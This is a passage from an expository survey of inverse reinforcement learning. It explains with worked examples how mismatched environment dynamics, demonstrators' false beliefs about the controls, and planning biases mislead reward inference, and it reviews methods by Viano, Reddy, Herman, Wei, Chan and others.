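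On the wrap-around grid, suppose that only the two rewards in the table fit what a demonstrator did on slippery ground. If the task is also on slippery ground, going right is best under both rewards, so nothing is lost. On firm ground, going right loses either nothing or 2 points a step compared with the best policy, depending on which reward is correct, and so does going left. Going up loses 1 point a step under either reward, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The recordings are therefore enough to identify the best policy on slippery ground but not on firm ground. Most existing methods would pick one of the two rewards arbitrarily and use it as if it were correct.

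Lazzati and Metelli designed this approach for ambiguity, and it protects against a wrong transition model only if the learner allows for that error. Their guarantee requires the true reward to be among the candidates. A learner that wrongly assumes firm ground and sees the demonstrator head right will discard every reward that penalises a straight move to the right. If the second reward is the true one, it will have been discarded, and the worst loss the learner calculates is not guaranteed to bound its actual loss.

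## Demonstrations made in an environment that differs from the learner's

A learner can have a perfect model of its own environment and still misread demonstrations from a different one. A self-driving car may learn from people who drove a car with better brakes, or a robot may train in a simulator that only approximates the building where people gave the demonstrations. Viano, Huang and colleagues study this problem for the maximum causal entropy method in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021). Their demonstrator acts well in its own environment. The learner knows the transition model of its own environment but not the demonstrator's, and it sees only how often the demonstrator visited each state. Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a useful guarantee about the reward for any mismatch. Viano and colleagues instead ask how much worse the learner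 will perform and how it can limit the loss.

### A ledge on a wet floor

Suppose a human demonstrator walks from a door to a desk, either across one cell beside a ledge or by a detour of two cells. The true reward is −1 for each cell, 10 for reaching the desk and −20 for a fall. On a dry floor nobody falls, so the ledge route is worth 9 and the detour 8, ignoring discounting, and the demonstrator always takes the ledge route. The learner is a robot on a wet floor, where it falls on 30% of its trips along the ledge route. For the robot, the ledge route is worth −1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 0, while the detour is still worth 8.

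| Count per walk | Demonstrator | Robot on the ledge | Robot on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge cells | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Detour cells | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Falls | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Arrivals at the desk | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

No mixture of the two routes matches the demonstrator's counts, because the robot can't use the ledge on every walk without sometimes falling. The difference in counts never reaches zero, so the learner's updates make the weights grow without limit. Their ratios settle at 3 for a ledge cell, −6 for a detour cell, 25 for an arrival and −25 for a fall. With these weights both routes are worth about 13, but the ledge stays worth slightly more, so the robot takes it on 96.5% of walks.

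The learner wrongly infers that ledges are rewarding. It also overestimates the penalty for the detour and halves the penalty for a fall relative to the reward for arriving. Under the true reward, the robot earns about 0.3 per walk instead of 8.

Viano and colleagues test whether matching is possible using linear equations that the learner's policy must satisfy. These require the visits flowing into each state to add up to the demonstrator's count for that state, and the action probabilities in each state to add up to one. According to their theorem, a matching policy exists exactly when the equations have a solution. The test correctly rules out matching in the ledge example, but passing it is necessary rather than sufficient, because the equations allow negative probabilities. Suppose one action reaches a good state 80% of the time and a bad state otherwise, while another action always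 reaches the bad state. If the demonstrator always reached the good state in its own environment, the equations have a solution, but it gives the two actions "probabilities" of 1.25 and −0.25.

### Copying bad luck

A mismatch between the two environments can also harm the learner when it is able to match how often the demonstrator visits each state. Viano and colleagues describe an agent with one decision. The good action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the bad action leads to a state that gives −1. In the demonstrator's environment, the good action sometimes fails, say 10% of the time, and leads to the bad state. In the learner's environment it never fails. The demonstrator always takes the good action and still ends up in the bad state in 10% of runs. To match those visits, the learner has to take the bad action in 10% of its runs.

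Their bound on the loss is

|V(π₁) − V(π₂)| ≤ γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × d(T_L, T_E)

π₁ is the policy the learner would have learned from demonstrations in its own environment, and π₂ is the policy it learns from demonstrations in the demonstrator's environment. Both policies' values are measured in the learner's environment under the true reward. |R|max is the largest absolute reward. T_L and T_E are the learner's and the demonstrator's transition models. The distance d between them is the largest total absolute difference in next-state probabilities over all state-action pairs. It lies between 0 and 2, and is 0.2 in this example. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, and the other appears because the transitions can differ at each of those steps.

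Because equal counts mean equal returns, the loss is the difference between the best possible returns in the two environments. This argument applies only when the learner can match the counts, so it does not cover the wet ledge.

The loss in the one-decision example is γ/(1 − γ) × d, which is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, although Viano and colleagues cite that example to show that the bound is tight. In one of their gridworlds, with that discount factor and rewards between −100 and 0, a difference of 20 percentage points in noise gives a bound of about 396,000, but no two policies there can differ by more than 10,000 in total discounted reward. The bound does establish that the loss shrinks to zero at least in proportion to the mismatch, but it is far too loose for a designer to estimate the loss from it.

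### Why the reward ignores actions

Viano and colleagues give rewards only to states, because the right action for reaching a goal depends on the environment. A driver with worn brakes has to brake early, and a learner that inferred a reward for early braking would also brake early in a car that doesn't need it. State-only rewards also mean the learner doesn't have to match how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. That would require the demonstrator's exact policy, but the same policy generally produces different state counts under a different transition model, so an exact match would be impossible. However, a reward on states alone can't penalize an action for using fuel or effort unless the state records that use.

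### Training against an opponent

The proposed remedy is to train the learner in a game that is harder than its real environment. At each step the learner, now called the player, controls the action with probability α. An opponent that minimises the player's reward controls it with probability 1 − α. The next state then has probability

α T_L(s′ | s, player's action) + (1 − α) T_L(s′ | s, opponent's action)

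For the player, this is like acting in an environment at a distance of up to 2(1 − α) from the learner's. The opponent's interference is meant to imitate the effect of whatever made the demonstrator's environment different. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Choose the opponent's strength, 1 − α, and start with arbitrary weights and policies.
2. Calculate how often the player and opponent together visit each state in the learner's environment.
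3. Raise the weight of every state that the demonstrator visited more often than they did, and lower the weight of every state that it visited less often.
4. Solve the game for the new weights. Each pair of actions, one for each side, has a Q-value. The player assumes the worst reply to each of its actions, so min Q replaces Q in the maximum causal entropy formulas for action probabilities and state values. The opponent picks the action that leaves the player worst off.
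5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the counts settle, then discard the opponent and keep the player's policy.

With α = 1 there is no opponent, and the method is ordinary maximum causal entropy learning. In the one-decision example, an opponent with strength 0.1 always takes the bad action, which accounts for all of the demonstrator's visits to the bad state. The player can then match the visit counts only by always taking the good action, so it reaches the good state every time once the opponent is removed. If the strength is only 0.05, the player still takes the bad action in 5.3% of runs.

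### Results in noisy gridworlds

Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm on four gridworlds and on ObjectWorld, a grid where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects and a neural network has to represent it. With a fixed probability, the agent jumped to a random cell instead of making the intended move. This probability was 0, 5 or 10% for the learner and between 0 and 20% for the demonstrator, so the distance d reached almost 0.4. They compared the algorithm with the standard method and with the best policy for the true reward.

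The paper reports returns only in plots. As the demonstrator's environment became noisier than the learner's, the standard method's return fell steadily, while the robust method's stayed much closer to that of the best policy. The robust method was sometimes slightly worse when the demonstrator's environment had little noise. A variant for continuous spaces also beat its standard counterpart, averaged over five runs, in a test where the agent had to steer around a low-reward region while noise pulled it towards the centre.

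Another experiment varied the opponent's strength while the learner's noise stayed at 5%. Without an opponent, performance fell as soon as the demonstrator's noise moved away from 5%. With an opponent of strength 0.05, it fell only once the demonstrator's noise passed 10%, and with a strength of 0.1, only once it passed 15%. Where both strengths were sufficient, the stronger opponent gave the lower return because it made the player needlessly cautious. The best strength is half the distance between the two transition models.

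The main plots somewhat overstate the method's performance, because for each learner environment they show the result for the best of four strengths between 0.05 and 0.2. Someone who doesn't know the true reward can't pick the best strength by comparing returns.

The standard method generally did well when the demonstrator's environment was less noisy than the learner's, although the robot on the ledge fails under the same kind of mismatch. The kind of noise probably explains the difference. A random jump can happen in any cell, so extra noise gives the agent little reason to change its route. On the wet floor, all the extra danger is in one cell, so the agent has a reason to avoid that cell.

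### What the opponent cannot repair

The robust method improves the learner's behaviour more than its estimate of the reward. In the one-decision example, the standard learner takes the good action 90% of the time, so its reward ranks the two states correctly. An agent that fully maximised that reward would take the good action every time. The loss comes from using the softened policy, which reproduces the demonstrator's failures as if they were choices. Viano and colleagues score the player's policy in the learner's own environment, so their results don't show whether the inferred weights would work in other environments.

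The opponent doesn't help on the wet ledge, where the reward itself is wrong. It can choose only among the robot's own actions, none of which dries the floor. Suppose it controls 30% of the moves, which nominally covers the distance of 0.6 between the dry and wet floors. The learned weights favour the ledge, so the opponent picks the detour, and the player makes up for the missing ledge visits by choosing the ledge every time. The robot then earns 0 per walk, slightly less than without an opponent.

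### Estimating the transition model

Setting the opponent's strength well requires at least a rough estimate of the demonstrator's transition model, and the demonstrations are a poor source for one. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that demonstrations show mostly good actions in desirable states, so they contain little information about what would happen elsewhere.

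Herman and colleagues therefore estimate the reward and the transition model together, choosing both to maximise the probability of the recorded actions and the states that followed. The demonstrator's actions also depend on the transition model, so even an action that nobody took provides evidence about that model. For example, if people avoid a short cut that the reward would otherwise favour, the short cut is probably unreliable.

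They tested this on a grid made from a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. Their method recovered more accurate transition models and policies than methods that estimated the transitions separately, especially from few demonstrations. It also did better when they transferred the results to a second image. However, they made the learner's problem easier by specifying in advance which cells were forest and that all forest cells behaved alike. If every cell could have its own transition probabilities, it would be much harder to tell a cell that is difficult to cross from one that the demonstrator dislikes.

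Newer methods often fit a transition model to recorded data and use it cautiously. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) describes one that penalizes actions in states where the model is uncertain. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the squared error in the reward is then at most the sum of a sampling term, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, and a term for the error in the transition model. Quadrupling the number of recordings halves the sampling term but does not remove the error from a badly chosen model.

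*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more detailed bound, which weights each error in a transition probability by the value of the state that the transition leads to. The bound implies that at least one reward compatible with the estimated model is close to the true reward. The learner may return a different compatible reward, so this doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate.

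*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) also uses an adversary, but lets it choose any transition model within a set distance of the demonstrator's. Such an adversary could make a dry floor wet. But the learner aims to reproduce the demonstrator's actions in the states it reaches, so a perfect imitator would still walk along the wet ledge. Someone also has to choose the distance, just as someone has to choose the opponent's strength.

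Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that knows the dynamics of both environments only from sampled transitions. They solve for both environments at once and prove that small errors in the demonstrator's estimated values then largely cancel. Estimating the reward in the demonstrator's environment first, then planning in the new one as if the estimate were exact, would carry errors from the first stage into the second. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Errors from the sampled transitions still remain. Many rewards also fit the demonstrations, so the designer has to select one by assuming the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If that assumption is false, more data will not correct the transferred reward.

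### Choosing where people demonstrate

The ambiguity about the ledge would disappear if the person also gave a demonstration on the wet floor. They would take the detour, and the learner would discover that they mind falling. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose from a set of environments with known transition models. The learner first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

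They tested this on sets of ten random 20-state environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. In the "evenly varied" sets, a reward learned in one environment transfers about equally badly to each of the others. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some pairs of environments are much more alike than others.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied |
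|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learning a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the improvement in the evenly varied sets comes from using several environments, while careful selection matters more in the unevenly varied ones. A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a direct copy of the demonstrator's actions, although transfer is a main reason for learning a reward. In a separate test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal and wandered evenly through the open cells, which showed that it had no preference among them.

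Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations in the available environments cannot reduce it.

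## Demonstrators who misjudge how the controls work

The people who walked along the dry ledge knew what their floor was like, but someone steering an unfamiliar machine may not know how it responds. A person who misjudges the machine chooses actions that would work if it behaved as they expect. A demonstrator's *internal dynamics* is the transition model they believe in, whether or not it is correct.

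In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people playing the Lunar Lander game. The players often crashed and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions would have made sense if gravity in the game were weaker. A learner that assumes the players know the true physics must either treat the crashes as random errors, although the crashes are too regular for that, or infer that the players hardly mind hitting the ground.

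A demonstrator with false internal dynamics plans as if it were in another environment, so the problem resembles the mismatch between the dry and wet floors. Here, however, the recordings come from the real environment and show where the demonstrator ended up, which may not be where it was trying to go. The second theorem of Hong and colleagues shows that the resulting error is limited when the internal dynamics are only slightly wrong, but a demonstrator's beliefs about the controls can be completely wrong.

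### Swapped buttons

Suppose a player moves a cursor along a row of cells with a goal at each end. The left button moves the cursor left and the right button moves it right, but the player believes the opposite. The player can always see the cursor, so they know the current state. On each press, they have a 90% chance of choosing the button they believe leads to their goal. They want to reach the goal on the right, but they press left three times and move the cursor three cells away from it.

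| Probability of three left presses | Player believes the buttons are normal | Player believes the buttons are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Player wants the left goal | 0.729 | 0.001 |
| Player wants the right goal | 0.001 | 0.729 |

A learner that assumes the player understands the controls uses only the first column. It concludes that the player wants the left goal, with odds of 729 to 1. Each further left press multiplies those odds by nine, so more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

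A learner that considers both beliefs equally likely can't tell which goal the player wants, because the entries on each diagonal are equal. If it starts out 95% sure that the player understands the buttons, it ends up about 95% sure of the left goal. This is still the wrong answer for this player, but at least the learner's confidence stays at about 95% however many more presses it sees.

The experimenter can break the tie by first asking the player to go to the goal on the right. If the player presses left three times on that task, the swapped belief becomes 729 times as likely as the normal one. If the player then presses left three times on a task with an unknown goal, the learner can be 99.7% sure that the player wants the goal on the right.

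Real players would soon notice the cursor going the wrong way, but Reddy and colleagues assume that a player's internal dynamics stay fixed. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine but still finds it unintuitive. Their method would not suit someone learning the controls during the recordings.

### Learning what the player expects

Reddy and colleagues infer the internal dynamics from the actions the player chooses on training tasks with known rewards. They can't use the usual method for learning a transition model, which is to record what follows each action, because the player expected something other than what happened.

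Each task i has its own reward Rᵢ and its own Q-function Qᵢ, but all tasks share one internal transition model T. The state values Vᵢ and the action probabilities πᵢ(a | s) follow from Qᵢ as in the maximum causal entropy method. Reddy and colleagues then solve this problem:

maximise Σ log πᵢ(a | s) over all recorded actions

subject to Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)] for every task, state and action

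The second line is the Bellman equation, which requires the Q-values to follow from the known reward and some transition model. If the player's goal is on the right, the left button can have the higher Q-value only if T gives it a better chance of moving the cursor right. Without this constraint, any Q-function that favours the recorded buttons would fit the recorded presses.

In practice, Reddy and colleagues allow small violations of the Bellman equation but penalize them in proportion to their squares. When there are too many states to check, they sample states and actions from a random policy. In continuous spaces, they simplify the internal model by giving each action only one expected outcome.

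One known task is rarely enough to infer how a demonstrator thinks the controls work. If a player has four buttons and the goal is always to the right, the recordings show which button they think moves right, but not which ones they think move up or down. Reddy and colleagues warn that the fitted model may even be one in which every action leads straight to the target. A second target helps because the same action in the same cell can't lead straight to both.

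They also test an assumption they call the *action intent prior*. It treats each press as an attempt at some action that really exists:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) f(a_int | s, a)

Here a is the button the player pressed, a_int is the action they would have taken if they had understood the controls, and f is the probability of each intended action. The sum runs over the possible intended actions. Under this assumption, the player may confuse left with right, but can't expect to jump across the screen if no button does that. Using this assumption requires the true transition model.

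An ordinary maximum causal entropy learner can use the fitted internal dynamics in place of the true dynamics when it infers the reward for a new task. A control system can also use them to correct the player's actions without knowing the goal. At each step, it predicts where the player expects to go and takes the action whose real outcome is closest to that prediction in Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the player with the swapped belief presses left, the system moves the cursor right.

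### Simulated players

The first simulation used a 7-by-7 grid in which any cell could be the target. One simulated player confused the four directions in the same way everywhere, while another confused them differently in different parts of the grid. Each provided 1,000 demonstrations per training task. Reddy and colleagues found that the fitted internal dynamics became more accurate with more training tasks, and that the first player's dynamics were much easier to infer. The action intent prior improved the results for the first player but had mixed effects for the second.

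A second simulation was based on a classic finding in psychology that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. The player had to move a point to a target. The arrow keys controlled the point's acceleration, but the player believed that they controlled its velocity and that it would stop as soon as the keys were released. The player therefore swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. From demonstrations on 49 tasks, the method correctly inferred that the player believed there was no inertia and that the keys directly controlled velocity. With corrected controls, the player mostly went straight to the target.

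The third simulation tested whether the method helps infer rewards. The demonstrator mixed up directions in the same way across the grid. Reddy and colleagues optimised a policy for the inferred reward and measured how much true reward it earned. The standard maximum causal entropy method failed when it used the true dynamics but inferred accurate rewards when it used the fitted internal dynamics.

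### Twelve people and a lunar lander

For the user study, Reddy and colleagues recruited nine men and three women with an average age of 24. The participants practised for 9 to 18 episodes, then played 45 episodes with normal controls and 45 with corrected ones. The order varied between participants so that practice would not favour either condition. The landing pad had nine possible positions, which served as the known tasks. Each person gave five uncorrected demonstrations per position.

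Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, determined the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these numbers and fitted a probability for each combination. To help each participant, they used a model fitted to the earlier participants' uncorrected games, and afterwards checked that the participant's own games led to the same model. Game speed mattered far more than the other six numbers. The fitted game was slower than the real one, which also means its forces were weaker.

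With corrected controls, the participants landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often. The paper shows the rates only in plots, but it reports test statistics of F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, both with p < 0.0001. These imply that the average improvement was about three times the standard deviation of the improvements across participants, so the effect was large and consistent. The participants also rated statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

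| Statement | Normal controls | Corrected controls |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The difference was statistically significant for every statement here except "My actions were carried out". People felt that the corrected craft did what they intended, even though it no longer always followed their key presses. With the normal controls they crashed constantly, yet on average they leaned towards agreeing that they understood the physics, so asking people whether they understand a machine may be a poor way to measure their understanding.

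It is less certain that the fitted model describes what the players believed. A player who knows the physics but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. The participants took only 18 actions a minute with the normal controls, compared with 84 with the corrected ones. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the real dynamics are too hard to plan with. The reason for the players' behavior matters little to a system that corrects controls, but it would matter to an instructor, because explaining gravity to a player who is only slow would not help.

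The corrected craft also moved 30% more slowly on average, which may have made it easier to land whatever the players believed about the controls. Reddy and colleagues interpret the better landings as a sign that the fitted model was accurate, but they did not include a third condition with a deliberately wrong model. They also did not infer rewards from the participants' games, so the evidence that the method improves reward inference comes only from simulated players.

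### Inferring wants and beliefs together

Demonstrators' goals are not always known. Recordings of drivers or animals, for example, rarely come with labels for each one's goals. It would be convenient to estimate the reward and the internal dynamics together from the recordings.

Herman and colleagues described this problem in 2016. Their general version has three unknowns: the reward, the transition model that the demonstrator believes in, and the true transition model. For each recorded step, the logarithm of its probability is

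log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)

The first term depends on the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs, and the second only on the true transition model P. We can therefore learn P from the recorded outcomes, but we have to infer both the reward and the beliefs from the actions. In their experiments with forest and open ground, Herman and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs were true, so each outcome also showed what the demonstrator believed. With that assumption, we would again infer the wrong goal for the player with the swapped buttons.

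Reddy and colleagues tested a variant without this assumption on their third simulation. The variant did better than chance but much worse than first learning the internal dynamics from known tasks. They link the result to Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis of how hard it is to infer a person's rationality and rewards at the same time.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that the two can't be separated in general. Take any reward R, transition model P and state values V that explain the demonstrator's behaviour. For any other transition model P′, the reward

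R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ Σ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

produces exactly the same Q-values, and therefore the same policy. For example, suppose that the cell on the cursor's right is worth 10 to the player, the cell on its left is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. A player who believes the buttons are swapped values the left button at 9 and the right button at 0. A learner that assumes normal buttons gets the same values by adding a reward of 9 for pressing left and −9 for pressing right. It then concludes that the player likes the left button.

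The learner can explain the demonstrator's behavior as a liking for a button only if the reward can depend on the action. If the learner allows rewards only for goals, it can still infer that the demonstrator wants the left goal when they want the one on the right.

### A prior on the demonstrator's accuracy

Wei and colleagues break the tie with a prior that says how accurate the demonstrator's internal dynamics are likely to be. For internal dynamics P̂, the prior probability is proportional to

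exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a))

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. The number λ expresses how strongly the analyst believes that the demonstrator understands the environment. The method looks for the reward and the internal dynamics that maximise the average of

log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

The demonstrator may believe anything when λ = 0, while a large λ forces its beliefs to agree with what happened. Wei and colleagues say that Herman and colleagues' method roughly corresponds to their lowest setting, λ = 0.001. That fits the general problem Herman and colleagues posed in 2016, but the demonstrator's beliefs were true in their 2016 experiments, which corresponds to λ = 1.

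This prior grows stronger with every recorded transition. Suppose both candidate beliefs about the buttons allow a 1% chance that a button does the opposite of what the player expects. Each press multiplies the prior odds in favour of the normal belief by 99 to the power λ. After three presses, the odds are still almost even if λ = 0.001, but 985 to 1 if λ = 0.5.

The prior can override a known goal. If the learner is told that the player wants the right-hand goal, each left press is nine times as likely under the swapped belief. With λ = 0.5, however, the prior multiplies the odds in favour of the normal belief by almost ten for each such press, which outweighs that evidence. No number of recordings would lead the learner to infer that the player has the buttons the wrong way round. The prior breaks the tie with the assumption that people are mostly right, so an analyst who suspects a false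 belief needs a small λ and some other source of evidence.

Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in demonstrators who do understand their environment. They first tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid, using 100 trajectories from a demonstrator that travelled from one corner to the opposite corner. They expressed the inferred reward as the probability that each cell is the goal.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal |
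|---|---|
| Transition model first, then reward | 0.36 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

Every method ranked the true goal highest. With λ = 0.001, the learner also gave high rewards to cells far from the goal, and the internal dynamics it inferred included diagonal moves towards the goal that the real grid did not allow. It explained the demonstrator's choices partly by attributing overly optimistic beliefs about movement to the demonstrator, which such a low λ did little to prevent. Higher values of λ worked better because this demonstrator's beliefs were accurate.

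A strong prior also makes the learner's policy more robust. When λ is large, the internal dynamics must match the recorded transitions but are unconstrained elsewhere. The method then approximately maximises the reward the demonstrator collected in the recordings, minus the value the learner expects under the internal dynamics. It can increase this difference by making the internal dynamics pessimistic wherever there are no recordings. The learner then plans for the worst outcomes there, so it avoids unfamiliar states. Viano and colleagues' opponent makes a learner cautious in a similar way, but it can also interfere where there are recordings.

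Earlier joint methods, including *Inverse Rational Control* (2018), worked on small problems with a table entry for each state. Wei and colleagues extended the approach to three simulated robots with continuous movements, each with three sets of background data and ten expert trajectories. They gave the accuracy term a hundred times the weight of the term that makes the model pessimistic. Their two algorithms did better than the alternatives in six of the nine settings and almost as well as the best in two more. They did worse in the last setting, where the background data covered little of the expert's behaviour, probably because the learner was too cautious.

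These results show that the method imitates well-informed demonstrators well from limited data, but not that it can discover what a misinformed demonstrator believes. Wei and colleagues leave finding suitable priors for biased demonstrators to future work.

### Evidence that separates belief from desire

More recordings of the same kind, even across many tasks, do not show whether a player misunderstands the controls or has different goals. A player who wrongly believes the left and right buttons are swapped, and who wants to reach the right goal and then the left one, presses the same buttons as a player who understands the controls and wants to reach the left goal first. Telling them apart requires knowing at least one goal or having other evidence of what the player believes about the buttons.

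Model-free methods, which use recorded transitions directly instead of estimating a transition model, don't avoid the problem either. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 application to people reading serialised fiction. Readers decide whether to pay for the next episode based partly on what they expect from it, and it is unclear how a researcher could specify or estimate that expectation. The model-free method instead uses the episodes that actually followed. If readers systematically expect better episodes than they get, the method will overestimate their enjoyment, because some of their purchases are explained by optimism.

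Changing the environment, as Villin and colleagues do, helps only if the demonstrator knows about the change. If an experimenter secretly rewires the buttons, the demonstrator will at first press the same ones as before, and the learner will learn nothing new about the goal.

Known goals can reveal a great deal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of an agent that is good enough at a wide range of known goals determines a transition model P̂ whose error is at most

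√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability of the transition, n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. When P is 0.5 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and 0.05 for n = 201. In the proof, the agent is given goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's first action then shows which way is more likely to succeed under its model.

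Goals that the agent must achieve in a single step don't limit how high or low the transition probabilities can be. If a player presses left to move one cell to the right, we learn that they think left is the better button, but not whether they expect it to work 90% of the time or 10%. To measure that probability, we need goals that take more than one step.

The theorem applies to competent agents, so the model recovered from them is close to the truth. Someone who mixes up the buttons fails at the simplest goals and so doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, although Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of those conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) studies agents that are better at some tasks than others, and looks for goals that isolate a single transition. A similar approach might work for a pilot who understands the main engine but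 misjudges the side thrusters.

Beliefs also remain harder to learn than desires when a simulation supplies examples of both. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a neural network with separate components for beliefs, desires and intentions. The simulated agents sometimes wrongly believed a place was open. Changing the network's estimate of an agent's desires reliably changed the goal it predicted, but changing its estimate of the agent's beliefs had a smaller effect, which depended on how much evidence of false beliefs the data contained. The data contained little such evidence, because at most five of the 24 places were closed in any episode.

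It may be easier to correct a false belief than to infer it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) proposes that a robot guided by a person should explain itself when its model differs from the person's. The robot stores what each action requires and changes, and can compare this with what the person seems to expect. An explanation could also help a learner whose only task is to infer the goal. Suppose someone tells the player which button is which, and the player switches from left to right. If the explanation changed only the player's belief, then the player wanted the goal on the right all along, and the learner can reinterpret the earlier recordings.

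## Biased demonstrators treated as rational

A player who believes the buttons are swapped plans sensibly from a false belief. Other demonstrators know exactly how their actions affect the world but plan badly, for example because they look only a few steps ahead or count on good luck. The usual Boltzmann model treats errors as random, but a bias consistently pushes choices in one direction, so the learner mistakes it for a preference.

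In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much harm it does to treat a biased demonstrator as rational. They also tested whether a learner that knows the bias still does worse than one watching a rational person. They simulated the people because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a volunteer and doesn't know a volunteer's true reward function.

### Eight changes to one equation

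A rational planner can find the value of each state by *value iteration*. It starts with all values at zero and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

The maximum is over actions. Chan and colleagues produce each bias by changing one part of this calculation.

| Part changed | Bias | The simulated person |
|---|---|---|
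| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Usually picks better actions, but not always |
| Transition model | Illusion of control | Thinks likely outcomes are even likelier than they are |
| Transition model | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Feels large amounts less than proportionally, and weighs losses and gains differently |
| Sum of rewards | Extremal | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
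| Discounting | Low discount factor | Gives little weight to later rewards |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Discounts steeply at first and gently later |

For the short horizon, the equation itself stays the same, but the person applies it only h times:

V₀(s) = 0, and the person acts on V_h instead of the settled values

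A reward more than h steps away therefore never enters the calculation, however large it is. Optimism replaces the transition model with

T_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) exp(ω [R(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)])

The demonstrator overestimates the probability of good outcomes when ω is positive and of bad outcomes when it is negative. The driver on the slip road, for example, has a near miss on 20% of attempts to accelerate, but with ω = 0.1 puts that risk at 1.2%. Accelerating then seems worth 8.6 instead of 3, more than the 7.1 for braking. A learner that knows the reward for a merge and the penalty for each step, and assumes that the driver is rational, can explain the acceleration only by giving near misses a *positive* reward of at least 0.5.

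### The reward beyond the horizon

Chan and colleagues use a 5-by-5 grid of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. In one example, the person walks to the nearby reward at the bottom. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if that reward were not much smaller than the one at the top, but someone who plans at most four steps ahead does it because the top reward is too far away to be included in their plan.

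In a simplified version, the far reward is 4, the near one is 1, the walk is a single choice, and there are no slips or discounting. There are 25 possible pairs of whole-number rewards, so the learner starts by giving the true pair a probability of 4%. Under its Boltzmann model with α = 1, someone with these rewards would choose the near one only 4.7% of the time. After one walk to the near reward, the probability of the true pair drops to 0.4%, and the learner is 88% sure that the near reward is at least as large as the far one. Each further walk to the near reward multiplies the odds that both are worth 4, relative to the true pair, by about ten.

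A learner that knew about the demonstrator's short horizon would conclude only that the near reward is above zero. That would leave 20 possible reward pairs and raise the probability of the true pair to 5%. The gain is small, but the learner would not be misled about the far reward.

### When a bias is informative

The main experiments used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, where each action led to one of two next states. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gives 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 recorded steps and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues scored it by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower is better, and a learner that ignored the recordings would score 4.16.

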